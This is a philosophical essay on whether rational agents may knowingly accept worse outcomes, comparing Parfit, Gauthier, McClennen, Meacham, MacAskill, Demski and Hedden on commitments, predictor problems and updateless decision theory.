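All sides agree that people can benefit from being disposed to accept a guaranteed loss. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a particular way in a given situation, and other people may be able to detect it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, even causal decision theorists would bind themselves beforehand to leave the $1,000. The claim that leaving the money is rational once the boxes are full goes further. Decades before MacAskill named Guaranteed Payoffs, philosophers were debating whether the benefit of having a disposition makes it rational to act on it, mostly using promises and threats instead of predictors.

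### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, holds that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if he does, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him and he will be unable to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is therefore rational. Under its influence, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Parfit thinks these acts are plainly irrational.

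His main opponent, David Gauthier, replied that the crazy acts were useful, because they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The acts now do only harm, though they still come from a disposition that was worth having.

Parfit argues that the benefits of a policy often come from the disposition rather than from the acts it leads to. If other people can tell who is trustworthy, a trustworthy person gets their help. Having to keep her word afterwards is a disadvantage that comes with the disposition. She can accept it in advance, as people accept the side effects of a medicine, without thinking that keeping her word is itself rational.

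On this position, someone who thinks an act is rational only if it is best for her cannot always act rationally when she would benefit from being disposed to act otherwise. If she acquires the disposition, she will later act irrationally, and failing to acquire it when she could is also irrational. Parfit accepts this. Guaranteed Payoffs does not by itself create the problem, since an agent can always comply with it by taking the best outcome whenever she knows the outcomes. But by complying she may lose the benefit of being someone who would not comply.

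### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill takes a similar view near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He proposes a "global expected utility theory", in which the right act, character, rule or anything else one might evaluate is the one with the highest expected utility. He favors the causal version. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Betrayal can be the right act there even if a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be, for example because the players will face many such dilemmas or because others can see what sort of people they are.

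MacAskill doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and only the act is irrational, so nothing is both. He also distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about developing pieces. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure is best to run, while CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so he says FDT is "not playing the same game". On this view, Guaranteed Payoffs constrains the standard for acts, and a procedure that sometimes violates it could still be the best one to have.

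Which disposition is right depends on whether the prediction has been made. Before the prediction in the bomb case, an agent who can still influence it does best, by causal standards, to be someone who would take Left. Once the predictor has put the bomb in Left, that disposition can no longer help her and will kill her if she keeps it. On the causal version of MacAskill's theory, she should then both take Right and become someone who takes Right.

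### Gauthier's two farmers

Gauthier thinks a good plan can make the acts within it rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbor's in two weeks. Each does better if they harvest together than alone. The neighbor will help her first if he believes she will help him in return. She is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so he will believe her only if she means it. She is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care about him, so breaking her word would have no bad consequences for her later.

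In Gauthier's figures for a version of the case, the farmer gets 5 if nobody helps her, 8 if both help, and 10 if she gets help and gives none. Once her crops are in, she has a choice between a certain 8 and a certain 10, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her not to help. But if she knows beforehand that she will reason this way, she can't sincerely promise to help, and she ends up with 5.

Gauthier concludes that she should help. He judges a way of deliberating by how well it makes one's life go, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. He considers an act rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. The farmer who can commit herself gets 8, while the farmer who always takes the best remaining act gets 5.

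An opponent can object that a method of choosing may be good for someone and still lead her to irrational acts, just as a belief may be good for her and still be false. Gauthier answers that beliefs have to meet a standard, truth, that is independent of how people form them, and he sees no reason to think that single acts have to meet a comparable one. Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs disagree, because they think that, at least under certainty, there is such a standard for acts, namely whether another available act would have been better.

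Parfit develops the comparison with belief by imagining a demon who rewards everyone who believes that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would be beneficial but false, and Gauthier agrees that beneficial beliefs about rationality can be false. So the benefits of accepting Gauthier's view cannot show that it is true. But Gauthier's 1994 argument also rests on his claim that an account of rationality that does not defeat the agent's own aim is preferable to one that does, though he concedes that the rival account is consistent.

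Gauthier applies his view even to the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised. A rich man will put $1,000,000 in your account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. He is very good at reading intentions, and he doesn't care whether you drink it. By morning the money is either in your account or it isn't, so drinking gets you only a day's illness. Kavka thinks drinking cannot be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, provided you formed the intention. He points out that you would gladly let someone strap you to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and a timer on the toxin, if that were the only way to get the million, and that simply deciding to drink would be less trouble. But someone strapped to a couch makes no choice in the morning, so the comparison supports wanting to be committed and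 leaves open whether choosing to drink would be rational.

### From failed threats to the 1994 test

In the 1980s, Gauthier also defended carrying out failed threats, including threats of nuclear retaliation. On this earlier view, an agent should do what she threatened if her reasons for making the threat were sound given what she knew at the time, and she had foreseen the situation she is now in.

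In 1994 he gave this up and added a condition. An agent should carry out a commitment only if she expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done with no commitment. The farmer's promise passes this test, because 8 is more than 5.

A threat normally fails it. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road, and one decides to stop contributing. He expects the other to maintain the lane alone because she needs it. She threatens to let it fall apart. Gauthier ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, but suppose shared upkeep is worth 10 to her, sole upkeep 6 and a ruined lane 0. If she means the threat and it has an 80 percent chance of working, the expected value of making it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than the 6 she would get by maintaining the lane alone.

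Suppose the neighbor ignores the threat. On Gauthier's earlier view, the threatener should carry it out by letting the lane fall apart, which gets her 0. Under the 1994 test, she compares that 0 with the 6 she would have had without threatening, so she keeps the lane in repair. She now knows that the threat was a mistake, however reasonable it looked. The farmer whose neighbor has helped with her harvest does not discover that her promise was a mistake, because it got her the help she wanted.

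The test has drawbacks. The farmer cannot sincerely make a threat if she knows that she will not carry it out should it fail. Some useful promises also become impossible. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that helping the neighbor will leave her with 0 instead of 8. Promising to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to her, more than 5. But if she is unlucky, the test no longer requires her to help, since 0 is less than 5. The neighbor can foresee this. A promise that holds only if she is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, less than the 9 he gets by harvesting alone, so he refuses. She ends up with 5 because she is disposed to apply the test. Gauthier admits that no account of reasons can guarantee the best prospects as judged from every point in time.

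Gauthier can still count carrying out some threats as rational, because he lets the agent assess a whole policy. If the farmer makes five threats like the one about the lane, and four succeed and she carries out the fifth, her policy brings her 40, against 30 with no threats. But a policy cannot include what he calls an "apocalyptic threat", one so disastrous to carry out that the loss would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

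We can also apply the 1994 test to the predictor cases. Suppose that in each case below the agent committed herself early enough to influence any prediction. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should break the commitment in every case.

| What she now knows | Keep it | Break it | Expected with no commitment | Gauthier's earlier view | Gauthier's 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbor has helped | 8 | 10 | 5 | Keep | Keep |
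| The neighbor has helped, but helping back is costly | 0 | 10 | 5 | Keep | Break |
| The threat about the lane has failed | 0 | 6 | 6 | Keep | Break |
| Both transparent boxes are full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 | Keep | Keep |
| There is a bomb in Left | −1,000,000 | −100 | −100 | Keep | Break |
| Omega's coin landed heads | $0 | $100 | $100 | Keep | Break |

In the last three rows, the earlier view gives the same verdicts as updateless decision theory. The 1994 test gives the updateless verdict on the transparent boxes but MacAskill's verdict on the bomb. One can therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs without accepting that the agent should burn to death to save $100. The bomb case is strong evidence against UDT and FDT for anyone who shares MacAskill's intuition, but it does not show that every departure from the principle is a mistake.

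Parfit challenges this middle position with an example. Two people are stranded on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which the first can see. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, the second man should refuse and die, and Gauthier accepted this. The later comparison seems to allow him to give in, since his disposition has turned out badly.

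So Parfit adds that without the disposition the man would have died some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even if he refuses the coconut and dies now, he will have lived longer than without the disposition, so the same comparison implies that he should let himself be killed over a coconut a few minutes before his rescue. Parfit sees no reason to die out of loyalty to a disposition merely because it was once useful.

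Gauthier could respond by counting only the benefits that a disposition still brings. That would save the man on the island, but it would also remove the reason for the farmer to keep her promise, because her trustworthiness may bring her no further benefit once the neighbor has helped. A test strict enough to handle the coconut case therefore comes close to Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Resolute choice

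The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the wider problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The philosopher Edward McClennen's solution is resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and lets it govern her later choices. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) distinguishes rules that really constrain people from mere maxims, and argues that the standard theory lets people treat rules only as maxims, so they must settle for a second-best result.

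Resolute choice rejects a condition called separability. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains it, an agent who satisfies this condition approaches each choice in a plan as though it were the first. What she should do later then depends only on what lies ahead. If the farmer reasons this way after the harvest, she chooses between 8 and 10 as if she had never promised anything. A resolute farmer takes her promise into account and chooses 8.

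Guaranteed Payoffs implies separability for choices under certainty because it ranks acts by their payoffs alone. An earlier plan can therefore matter only if it changes those payoffs. McClennen does not assume that the farmer enjoys keeping to her plans. If she did, keeping her promise might have the higher utility, and the principle would then require her to keep it.

But an agent can reject separability without ever violating Guaranteed Payoffs. McClennen developed resolute choice for agents who don't evaluate options as expected utility theory requires, according to *Connections* (2012), the online version of a chapter from his 1990 book. Suppose 34 of 100 lottery tickets let the holder choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 33 percent chance of $2,500, and planning to take the sure money gives her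 a 34 percent chance of $2,400. She might prefer the first plan but, after drawing a winning ticket, prefer the sure $2,400. If she is resolute, she gambles as planned. Guaranteed Payoffs does not forbid this, because she doesn't know how the gamble will turn out. Resolute choice conflicts with the principle only when a plan leads to a choice whose outcomes she knows.

A resolute farmer violates Guaranteed Payoffs only if she can still break her word after the harvest, because she then knowingly takes the worse outcome by helping. If resolving to help has left her unable to do anything else, she has only one option and cannot violate the principle. Bermúdez (2010) raises a related difficulty, that resolute choice looks compelling from a perspective other than the one from which it could guide action. The farmer can see the value of the whole plan when she makes it, but she has to act on it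 after she already has her neighbor's help. A resolute chooser will say that nothing obliges her to forget the plan at that point, but defenders of separability reject this claim.

### Cohesive decision theory

Gauthier's account requires the farmer to have made a promise, and McClennen's requires the agent to have adopted a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a theory that requires neither. On this theory, an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she ever thought about binding herself.

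Meacham developed it in reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her better off. So she takes them all, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues attribute this outcome to her inability to bind herself to stopping, not to a flaw in the standard theories of choice. Meacham replies that a case in which she can bind herself is a different case. He argues that if another theory lets her avoid disaster in the original case, the standard theories' failure to do so counts against them.

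His alternative is cohesive decision theory. A strategy assigns an act to every combination of credences, utilities and options that the agent might have. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w C₀(w : s) × U₀(w)

where w is a way the world might be, C₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and "w : s" means w on the supposition that she follows s. She finds the best strategy and does what it prescribes for her present situation. For C₀, Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all, since the ones she happened to have first seem an arbitrary choice.

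Meacham's theory is very close to updateless decision theory (UDT), which also ranks whole policies by the prior. The main difference is that UDT treats the agent as an algorithm that chooses for every process computing the same output, while Meacham's theory comes in ordinary evidential and causal versions. Under the evidential version, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are full and, by the same reasoning, takes Left in the bomb case. The causal version can comply with Guaranteed Payoffs in the bomb case. If the predictor died before the agent was born, none of her strategies could have influenced the prediction, so her best strategy is to take Right.

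Meacham admits that his theory has strange results, including the evidential verdict on the transparent boxes. Another concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so she should go according to the theory, even though she will probably drink.

Some people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replies that the objection is circular if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences. He thinks we should judge a theory by how intuitive its prescriptions are. But by that standard, anyone who finds taking Left absurd has a reason to reject the evidential version.

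Philosophers seem to have paid little attention to cohesive decision theory. Meacham introduces it mainly to show that some rule can avoid Eve's disaster without binding, and he discusses its independent interest in a long footnote. People who work on UDT have since noticed that the two theories are similar.

### Should the best procedure choose the best acts?

Demski objects to MacAskill's judging acts, policies and decision procedures separately, because this allows the best decision procedure to choose acts that are not the best. On Demski's view, the best procedure should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. Distinguishing the levels makes the mismatch clearer but does not remove it. The objection resembles Gauthier's complaint that, on the usual account, a rational agent has to outwit her own rationality.

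Demski also uses MacAskill's own theory to argue against him. If the theory can evaluate anything, it can evaluate what the agent's algorithm outputs when she sees a bomb. Changing that output would also change the output of the predictor's simulation, so "Left" is the best output even by causal standards, although taking Right is the best act. The agent produces the output and performs the act in a single decision, so she can't follow both judgments. MacAskill's definition gives no reason why the judgment about the act should take priority.

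A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can answer that the agent is choosing an act rather than a disposition, and that she cannot change a simulation that ended long ago. This answer is natural, but it relies on a causal view of what she controls, which a functional decision theorist rejects.

The broader demand that the levels agree is also open to question. Parfit thinks any good theory should allow that irrationality can bring rewards. Meacham gives more ordinary examples, such as someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She may now hope that she bets on heads, whatever her theory later recommends. Her present hope and the later recommendation can differ because she will have lost information, not because her theory is at fault.

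Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to lose information, change their values or depart from their theory. Even for the remaining agents, evidential decision theory sometimes recommends acting on a different theory, as it does before someone faces the transparent boxes. Meacham counts this against evidential decision theory, so Demski's demand is not limited to people who favor UDT. But Meacham treats such failures as one consideration among several. MacAskill can grant that a mismatch between levels is unattractive and still think it is worse to knowingly burn to death to save $100.

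### Commitment theory

Schmied's July 2026 proposal would divide the subject into decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory", which would study how people should commit their future selves, including to irrational choices. Schmied asks the reader to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In the bomb case, someone who has made this commitment will take Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks such commitments are possible because people already do something similar when they decide at night to get up early. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep one in front of a bomb.

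To support this division, Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is semantic. Christiano holds that academic decision theorists and their critics on LessWrong have different ideas of what decision theory is for, which questions are interesting, and what words like "right" mean. MacAskill makes a similar point in his remark about different games.

Schmied prefers one general commitment, the great commitment, to MacAskill's many separate evaluations, partly because it covers situations nobody prepared for. Suppose Omega's coin was bound to land as it did. Once the agent knows the result, a theory that evaluates dispositions by her present knowledge gives no weight to the other outcome, which was never possible. The great commitment still requires her to pay.

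The proposal does remove one source of confusion. If defenders of FDT recommend only a commitment, Parfit and MacAskill can partly agree with them, since both allow that a person may have good reason to become someone who takes Left.

But Schmied is wrong to call the great commitment good by definition, because what it would have been good to commit to earlier may not be good to commit to now. If an agent first thinks about committing to pay Omega after she has seen heads, the commitment will only cost her $100. To accept the whole of the great commitment, she would already have to think that possibilities she has ruled out should count.

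The dispute also returns when someone who has made the great commitment finds a bomb in Left. If she can still take Right, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to, but doing so would break her commitment. Schmied describes keeping the commitment as "acting correctly" in a sense that does not belong to decision theory, but the agent still has to decide whether to keep it. If her commitment is so strong that she cannot take Right, advice is useless to her. Parfit would still deny that taking Left becomes rational just because her own disposition prevents her from doing anything else.

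Christiano's remark applies to the question of what sort of agent to become, which Guaranteed Payoffs does not address. It applies less well to the bomb case, because MacAskill and Demski are both answering which box the agent should take. Schmied sympathizes with the usual LessWrong view that taking Left is the right decision and Guaranteed Payoffs is false.

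## Should a choice be judged by present knowledge or by the prior?

MacAskill and Demski agree about what each box in the bomb case would do to the agent, what she believed before she saw the bomb, and what she knows afterwards. They disagree about whether her prior beliefs or her present knowledge should guide her choice. Demski uses the prior. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that expected utility calculated from the prior is not a compelling standard. A small bet raises the same question with lower stakes.

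### A bet with a predictor

The bet comes from a commenter on MacAskill's essay. A reliable predictor offers an agent a fair coin toss at good odds. If she calls it correctly, she can demand $2. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay $1 or back out. But the predictor pays a winner only after predicting that she would have paid if she had lost. The bet has no other effect on her life. If the predictions are always right, the payoffs are:

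| | She wins the toss | She loses the toss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on losing | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 |
| Back out on losing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent calls heads and the coin lands tails. She is now certain that paying will cost her $1 and backing out will cost nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out. But a policy of paying is worth 50 cents more than one of backing out when judged by the prior, so an updateless agent pays.

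If the predictor is right about her with probability r, paying is worth r × $1 − $0.50 and backing out is worth (1 − r) × $1. Paying is the better policy only if r is above 75 percent.

The commenter objects that Guaranteed Payoffs prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across different ways the world might have gone. The dollar she pays after losing is the price of the $2 she would have collected after winning. A later reply to that comment gives a more familiar example, in which an honest person refuses to say whether she has committed a crime. If she answered whenever she was innocent, her silence would reveal her guilt whenever she was guilty, so she stays silent even when she is innocent. Ordinary causal reasoning can often support her silence because someone may question her again, but the coin bet is not repeated.

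### Is she like an unlucky gambler?

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compares the objection from Guaranteed Payoffs to criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. Someone who takes Left has made a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor. Demski thinks that if she then finds a bomb, she is like a gambler who complains after the dice have landed that the bet no longer looks rational. The commenter who proposed the coin bet likewise compares the objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for boarding it.

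A bad result does not show that a choice was bad, and Guaranteed Payoffs does not imply otherwise. The passengers found out about the crash when they had no choice left to make, and a gambler who has lost her stake is usually in the same position. The agent in front of the bomb, however, finds out about it before she chooses. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash, and nobody thinks that this passenger should board just because most planes land safely.

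Under updateless decision theory, too, that passenger should stay at the gate. Being willing to board doomed planes does not make planes any safer, so the best policy by the prior is to avoid them. But being willing to take Left makes a bomb very unlikely. The coin bet is a better comparison than the plane or the dice, because the loser still has a choice and her willingness to pay would have earned her the $2.

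Demski also gives a more exact model, a game tree with one player. The tree orders the chance events and the player's possible moves, and a strategy specifies a move for every situation she might face. In most such trees, the best strategy also makes the best move at every point the player might reach, because replacing a worse move with a better one raises the average payoff. This changes if a predictor simulates the player after a winning toss to find out what she would do after a losing one.

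- She wins the toss (probability ½). The simulated player, who seems to have lost, pays or backs out. The real player gets $2 if the simulation pays and nothing if it backs out.
- She loses the toss (probability ½). The real player pays $1 or backs out.

The two situations look the same to her, so a strategy must prescribe the same move in both. The best strategy is "Pay", which is worth $0.50, although backing out is $1 better if we consider only the case where she has really lost. Demski describes UDT as requiring only that the strategy be best as a whole, not that it be best within each part of the tree.

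The model makes UDT's standard precise, but it does not quite describe an agent who violates Guaranteed Payoffs. A player who seems to have lost cannot tell whether she is the simulation, so she is uncertain of the state and the principle does not apply to her. If the predictor works without a simulation, she can be certain that she has lost. But then her winnings depend on what she would have done in a part of the tree that the game never reached, and an ordinary game tree cannot represent that.

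Demski defends using the prior by arguing that a decision problem should clearly specify how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's "construction". We should then judge agents by how well they handle the whole construction. MacAskill's story has a construction because it includes a predictor and an error rate, and in that construction people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. If the story said only that Left kills the agent and Right costs her $100, causal and evidential decision theorists would treat it as the same problem, but Demski would treat it as a very different one. He accepts a version of Guaranteed Payoffs that applies when the prior itself leaves no uncertainty.

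Demski's rule makes sense for someone comparing theories by their results, since that person needs to know who will end up facing the problem. An agent facing the problem would find the rule harder to apply. She might wake in front of the two boxes with no idea how she got there, knowing only that Left will kill her. Under Demski's rule, she would still need an opinion about how the problem was set up before she could decide whether to take Left.

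### The sandwich objection

MacAskill meant his example of the avocado and hummus sandwiches to show that nobody should choose by the prior. He also found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard in their paper. Demski replied that they concentrated on cases where uncertainty about logic makes expected utility by the prior hard to define.

Demski replied to the sandwich example that a policy can respond to evidence, so an updateless agent who learns that she prefers hummus eats hummus. But he added that judging policies by the prior does not always lead to the same choice as updating, and that a predictor can bring back the result MacAskill found absurd, in which someone eats the sandwich she likes less.

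Suppose again that the prior probability of preferring avocado is 70 percent, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. A café owner gives a free dessert, worth 1, to customers who prefer avocado, but only if she predicts that they would have eaten avocado even if they had turned out to prefer hummus. Her predictions are always right.

| | Prefers avocado (70%) | Prefers hummus (30%) | Average |
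|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the preferred sandwich | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always eat avocado | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

An updateless customer who discovers that she prefers hummus will eat the avocado sandwich and get no dessert. MacAskill would presumably find this as absurd as the original verdict, while Demski could call it another good bet that happened to lose. The objection is therefore mistaken about ordinary lunches. When someone has predicted the choice, the objection amounts to the same intuition as Guaranteed Payoffs and gives no further reason to accept the principle.

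### Rationality at a single time

A more general argument for judging a choice by present knowledge comes from the philosophy of belief. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the attitudes a person rationally ought to have at one moment (as a "time-slice") do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. Her beliefs about what she thought yesterday should play the same role as her beliefs about what other people think. Sarah Moss defends a similar view.

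Hedden imagines a woman who enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine destroys her body and creates one perfect duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman who entered. But we can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe from her evidence alone.

The argument extends to the coin bet. Suppose the woman calls heads in New York and the duplicate in Los Angeles learns that the coin landed tails. If what the duplicate should do depends only on what she now knows and wants, she can decide whether to pay without first settling who made the bet. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) also applies his approach to action, arguing that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions. He uses this to answer arguments that infer which beliefs and preferences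 are rational from how rational agents will behave over time.

One such argument is that people who don't keep their beliefs consistent over time will accept bets that guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, an agent thinks E is 50 percent likely, and that H is 75 percent likely if E is true. But if she learns E, her credence in H will be only 65 percent. A bookie offers her two bets now, and a third if she learns E. Each bet looks fair to her when he offers it, and he adds a cent to each so that she accepts.

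| | First two bets | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and H are both true | $30 | −$35 | −$5 |
| E is true, H is false | −$70 | $65 | −$5 |
| E is false | −$5 | Not offered | −$5 |

She loses a cent or two less than $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best, by her own judgment, to accept the bets in front of her, though both would prefer the result if both refused. He concludes that neither self need be irrational, just as neither prisoner need be. Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs can say something similar about an agent who backs out of the coin bet. Her earlier self would have wanted her to pay, but that self has no special authority over her.

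However, this defense does not exclude updateless decision theory. Hedden holds that there is a single rational prior, and that a person's credences at any time should be that prior conditional on her total evidence at that time. An updateless agent could use the same prior without conditioning it, find the best policy, and do what that policy prescribes for someone with her present evidence. This rule does not depend on her past either. Under it, the duplicate in Los Angeles should pay whether or not she is the woman from New York. Hedden's view therefore counts against resolute choice, which gives weight to plans the agent actually made, but not against choosing by a prior that no earlier self held.

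A defender of present knowledge must add that rational choice weighs outcomes by everything the agent now knows in order to exclude UDT. Hedden comes close to saying this when he describes rationality as believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective on the world. The loser's perspective includes her knowledge that she has lost, but an updateless agent has that knowledge too and uses it to find out which part of her policy applies.

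Other philosophers think rationality includes requirements that span time. Podgorski argued in 2016 that such requirements govern mental processes like reasoning. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds his cases unconvincing but allows that processes might be subject to requirements derived from more basic ones that apply at a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one requirement over time, that people fill in the details of their partial plans. Accepting this requirement would not settle the coin bet, since someone can be required to fill in a plan without being required to carry it out at a guaranteed loss.

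Present knowledge also matters more to an agent who cares only about what happens to herself and not to her copies. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that UDT cannot represent such an agent, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me". If she sees the bomb, she reasons that taking Left will kill her if she is real and that her choice does not matter if she is a simulation, so she takes Right. Another commenter replied that even this agent would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first agreed, but did not know how to answer someone who says that she made no such commitment and may now rationally take Right.

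### Paying not to look

Agents who comply with Guaranteed Payoffs may have to avoid information. This is surprising given a well-known theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. As Neth (2023) explains in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, an ideal agent who maximizes expected utility always prefers to learn more before she decides, as long as learning costs nothing.

The reasoning is short. Let P(e) be the probability of making observation e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a given e. An agent who decides now must choose one act for every possible observation, so the most she can expect is

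maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a | e)

If she looks first, she can choose a different act for each observation, and she expects

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e)

The expected utility of observing first and then choosing cannot be smaller than that of choosing now, because after each observation the best act is at least as good as any act chosen in advance. Take a person with an appointment who thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely. If she decides now, she takes the bus, with an expected utility of −0.5. If she hears a traffic report first, she walks in heavy traffic and takes the bus in light traffic, for an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.

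The theorem does not hold when looking changes the odds. Suppose the coin in the bet has landed under a cup. If the agent leaves the cup alone, a clerk will look later and transfer whatever the agent or the predictor owes. If she lifts the cup, she decides whether to pay. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs will refuse to pay if she sees that she has lost. If the predictor makes the prediction after she decides whether to look, then looking is worth nothing to her and leaving the cup alone is worth 50 cents. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both pay up to 50 cents not to look.

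If the predictor has already made the prediction, the two theories disagree. The evidential decision theorist will still pay to avoid looking, just as she would pay to avoid seeing inside the box in Newcomb's problem. The causal decision theorist will look, because looking can no longer affect the prediction and may save her a dollar. Looking does not harm an updateless agent in either version, since she will pay whether she looks or not.

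Refusing free information is not always irrational. Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain she will respond to evidence perfectly rationally. When he grades papers, he prefers not to know the students' names, because he might give too much weight to how someone did last time. In the bus example, suppose there is a probability q that the traffic report will confuse the traveler into making the wrong choice each time. Always choosing wrongly is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5, so listening is worth −1.5q, and she does better to switch off the radio if q is above one-third.

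A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can therefore say that avoiding information is sometimes sensible. But the traveler and the grader avoid it because they might misuse it, while the agent who leaves the cup alone avoids it because she expects to use it exactly as Guaranteed Payoffs says a rational agent should. Defenders can explain this by saying that the information was never free, since the predictor in effect charges her 50 cents for being able to act on it. This is correct, but an updateless agent can look without being charged.

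### Which prior?

Causal and evidential decision theorists can advise an agent from her present credences, though the causal theorist also needs her views about what causes what. An updateless theorist needs a prior as well, and it is not obvious which one. The probabilities are given in textbook problems, but elsewhere the agent has to supply them, and what she should do can depend on credences about possibilities that no longer affect her.

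In the coin bet, for example, she might have started with a credence of h that the predictor would check whether winners were willing to pay, and 1 − h that it would pay every winner. The policy of paying is worth $0.50 either way. Backing out is worth (1 − h) × $1, because it earns $2 half the time if the predictor doesn't check. Paying is therefore the better policy only if h is above one-half. After losing, she has to work out whether it was before she can decide whether to hand over a dollar, although nothing she will receive depends on the answer. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs can keep the dollar without working this out.

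The choice of prior is even harder when a bet depends on a mathematical fact, because updateless theorists have to decide how much mathematics the prior should include. Suppose the bet is on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and the agent has just computed the digit and lost. If her prior gives even and odd equal probability, the policy of paying is still worth 50 cents. If her prior includes every mathematical truth, she was certain to lose, and paying was never worth anything. Meacham's preferred prior, the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all, does not clearly settle the matter, because she learned the digit by calculation rather than by observing the world.

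An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on all the facts, and a predictor could take advantage of this. If she decides in advance which facts she will respond to, she has to rely on the prior she has at the time, which may be badly wrong.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also omit possibilities the agent has never conceived. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 essay, asks what an updateless agent should do when she learns of one. The essay is motivated by the worry that early AI systems might commit to policies before they have thought of everything relevant. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior she now thinks she should have started with, had she been aware of the possibility all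 along. The open-minded agent then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what she has already done.

The essay uses the game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head toward each other and each can swerve or drive straight. The other driver can predict Alice perfectly and moves first, and she sees that move before making her own. Suppose winning is worth 1 to her, being the only one to swerve is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10. An ordinary driver will swerve if Alice would fail to swerve when he drives straight, and will drive straight if she would swerve in response. A "crazy" driver goes straight whatever Alice would do.

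| If the other driver goes straight, Alice | Against an ordinary driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| goes straight | 1 | −10 |
| swerves | −1 | −1 |

Once Alice sees the other driver go straight, she is choosing between a certain −10 and a certain −1, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should swerve. Judged by the prior, the better policy depends on her credence p that the driver is crazy. Going straight has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p and swerving is worth −1, so going straight is better if p is below 2/11, or about 18 percent.

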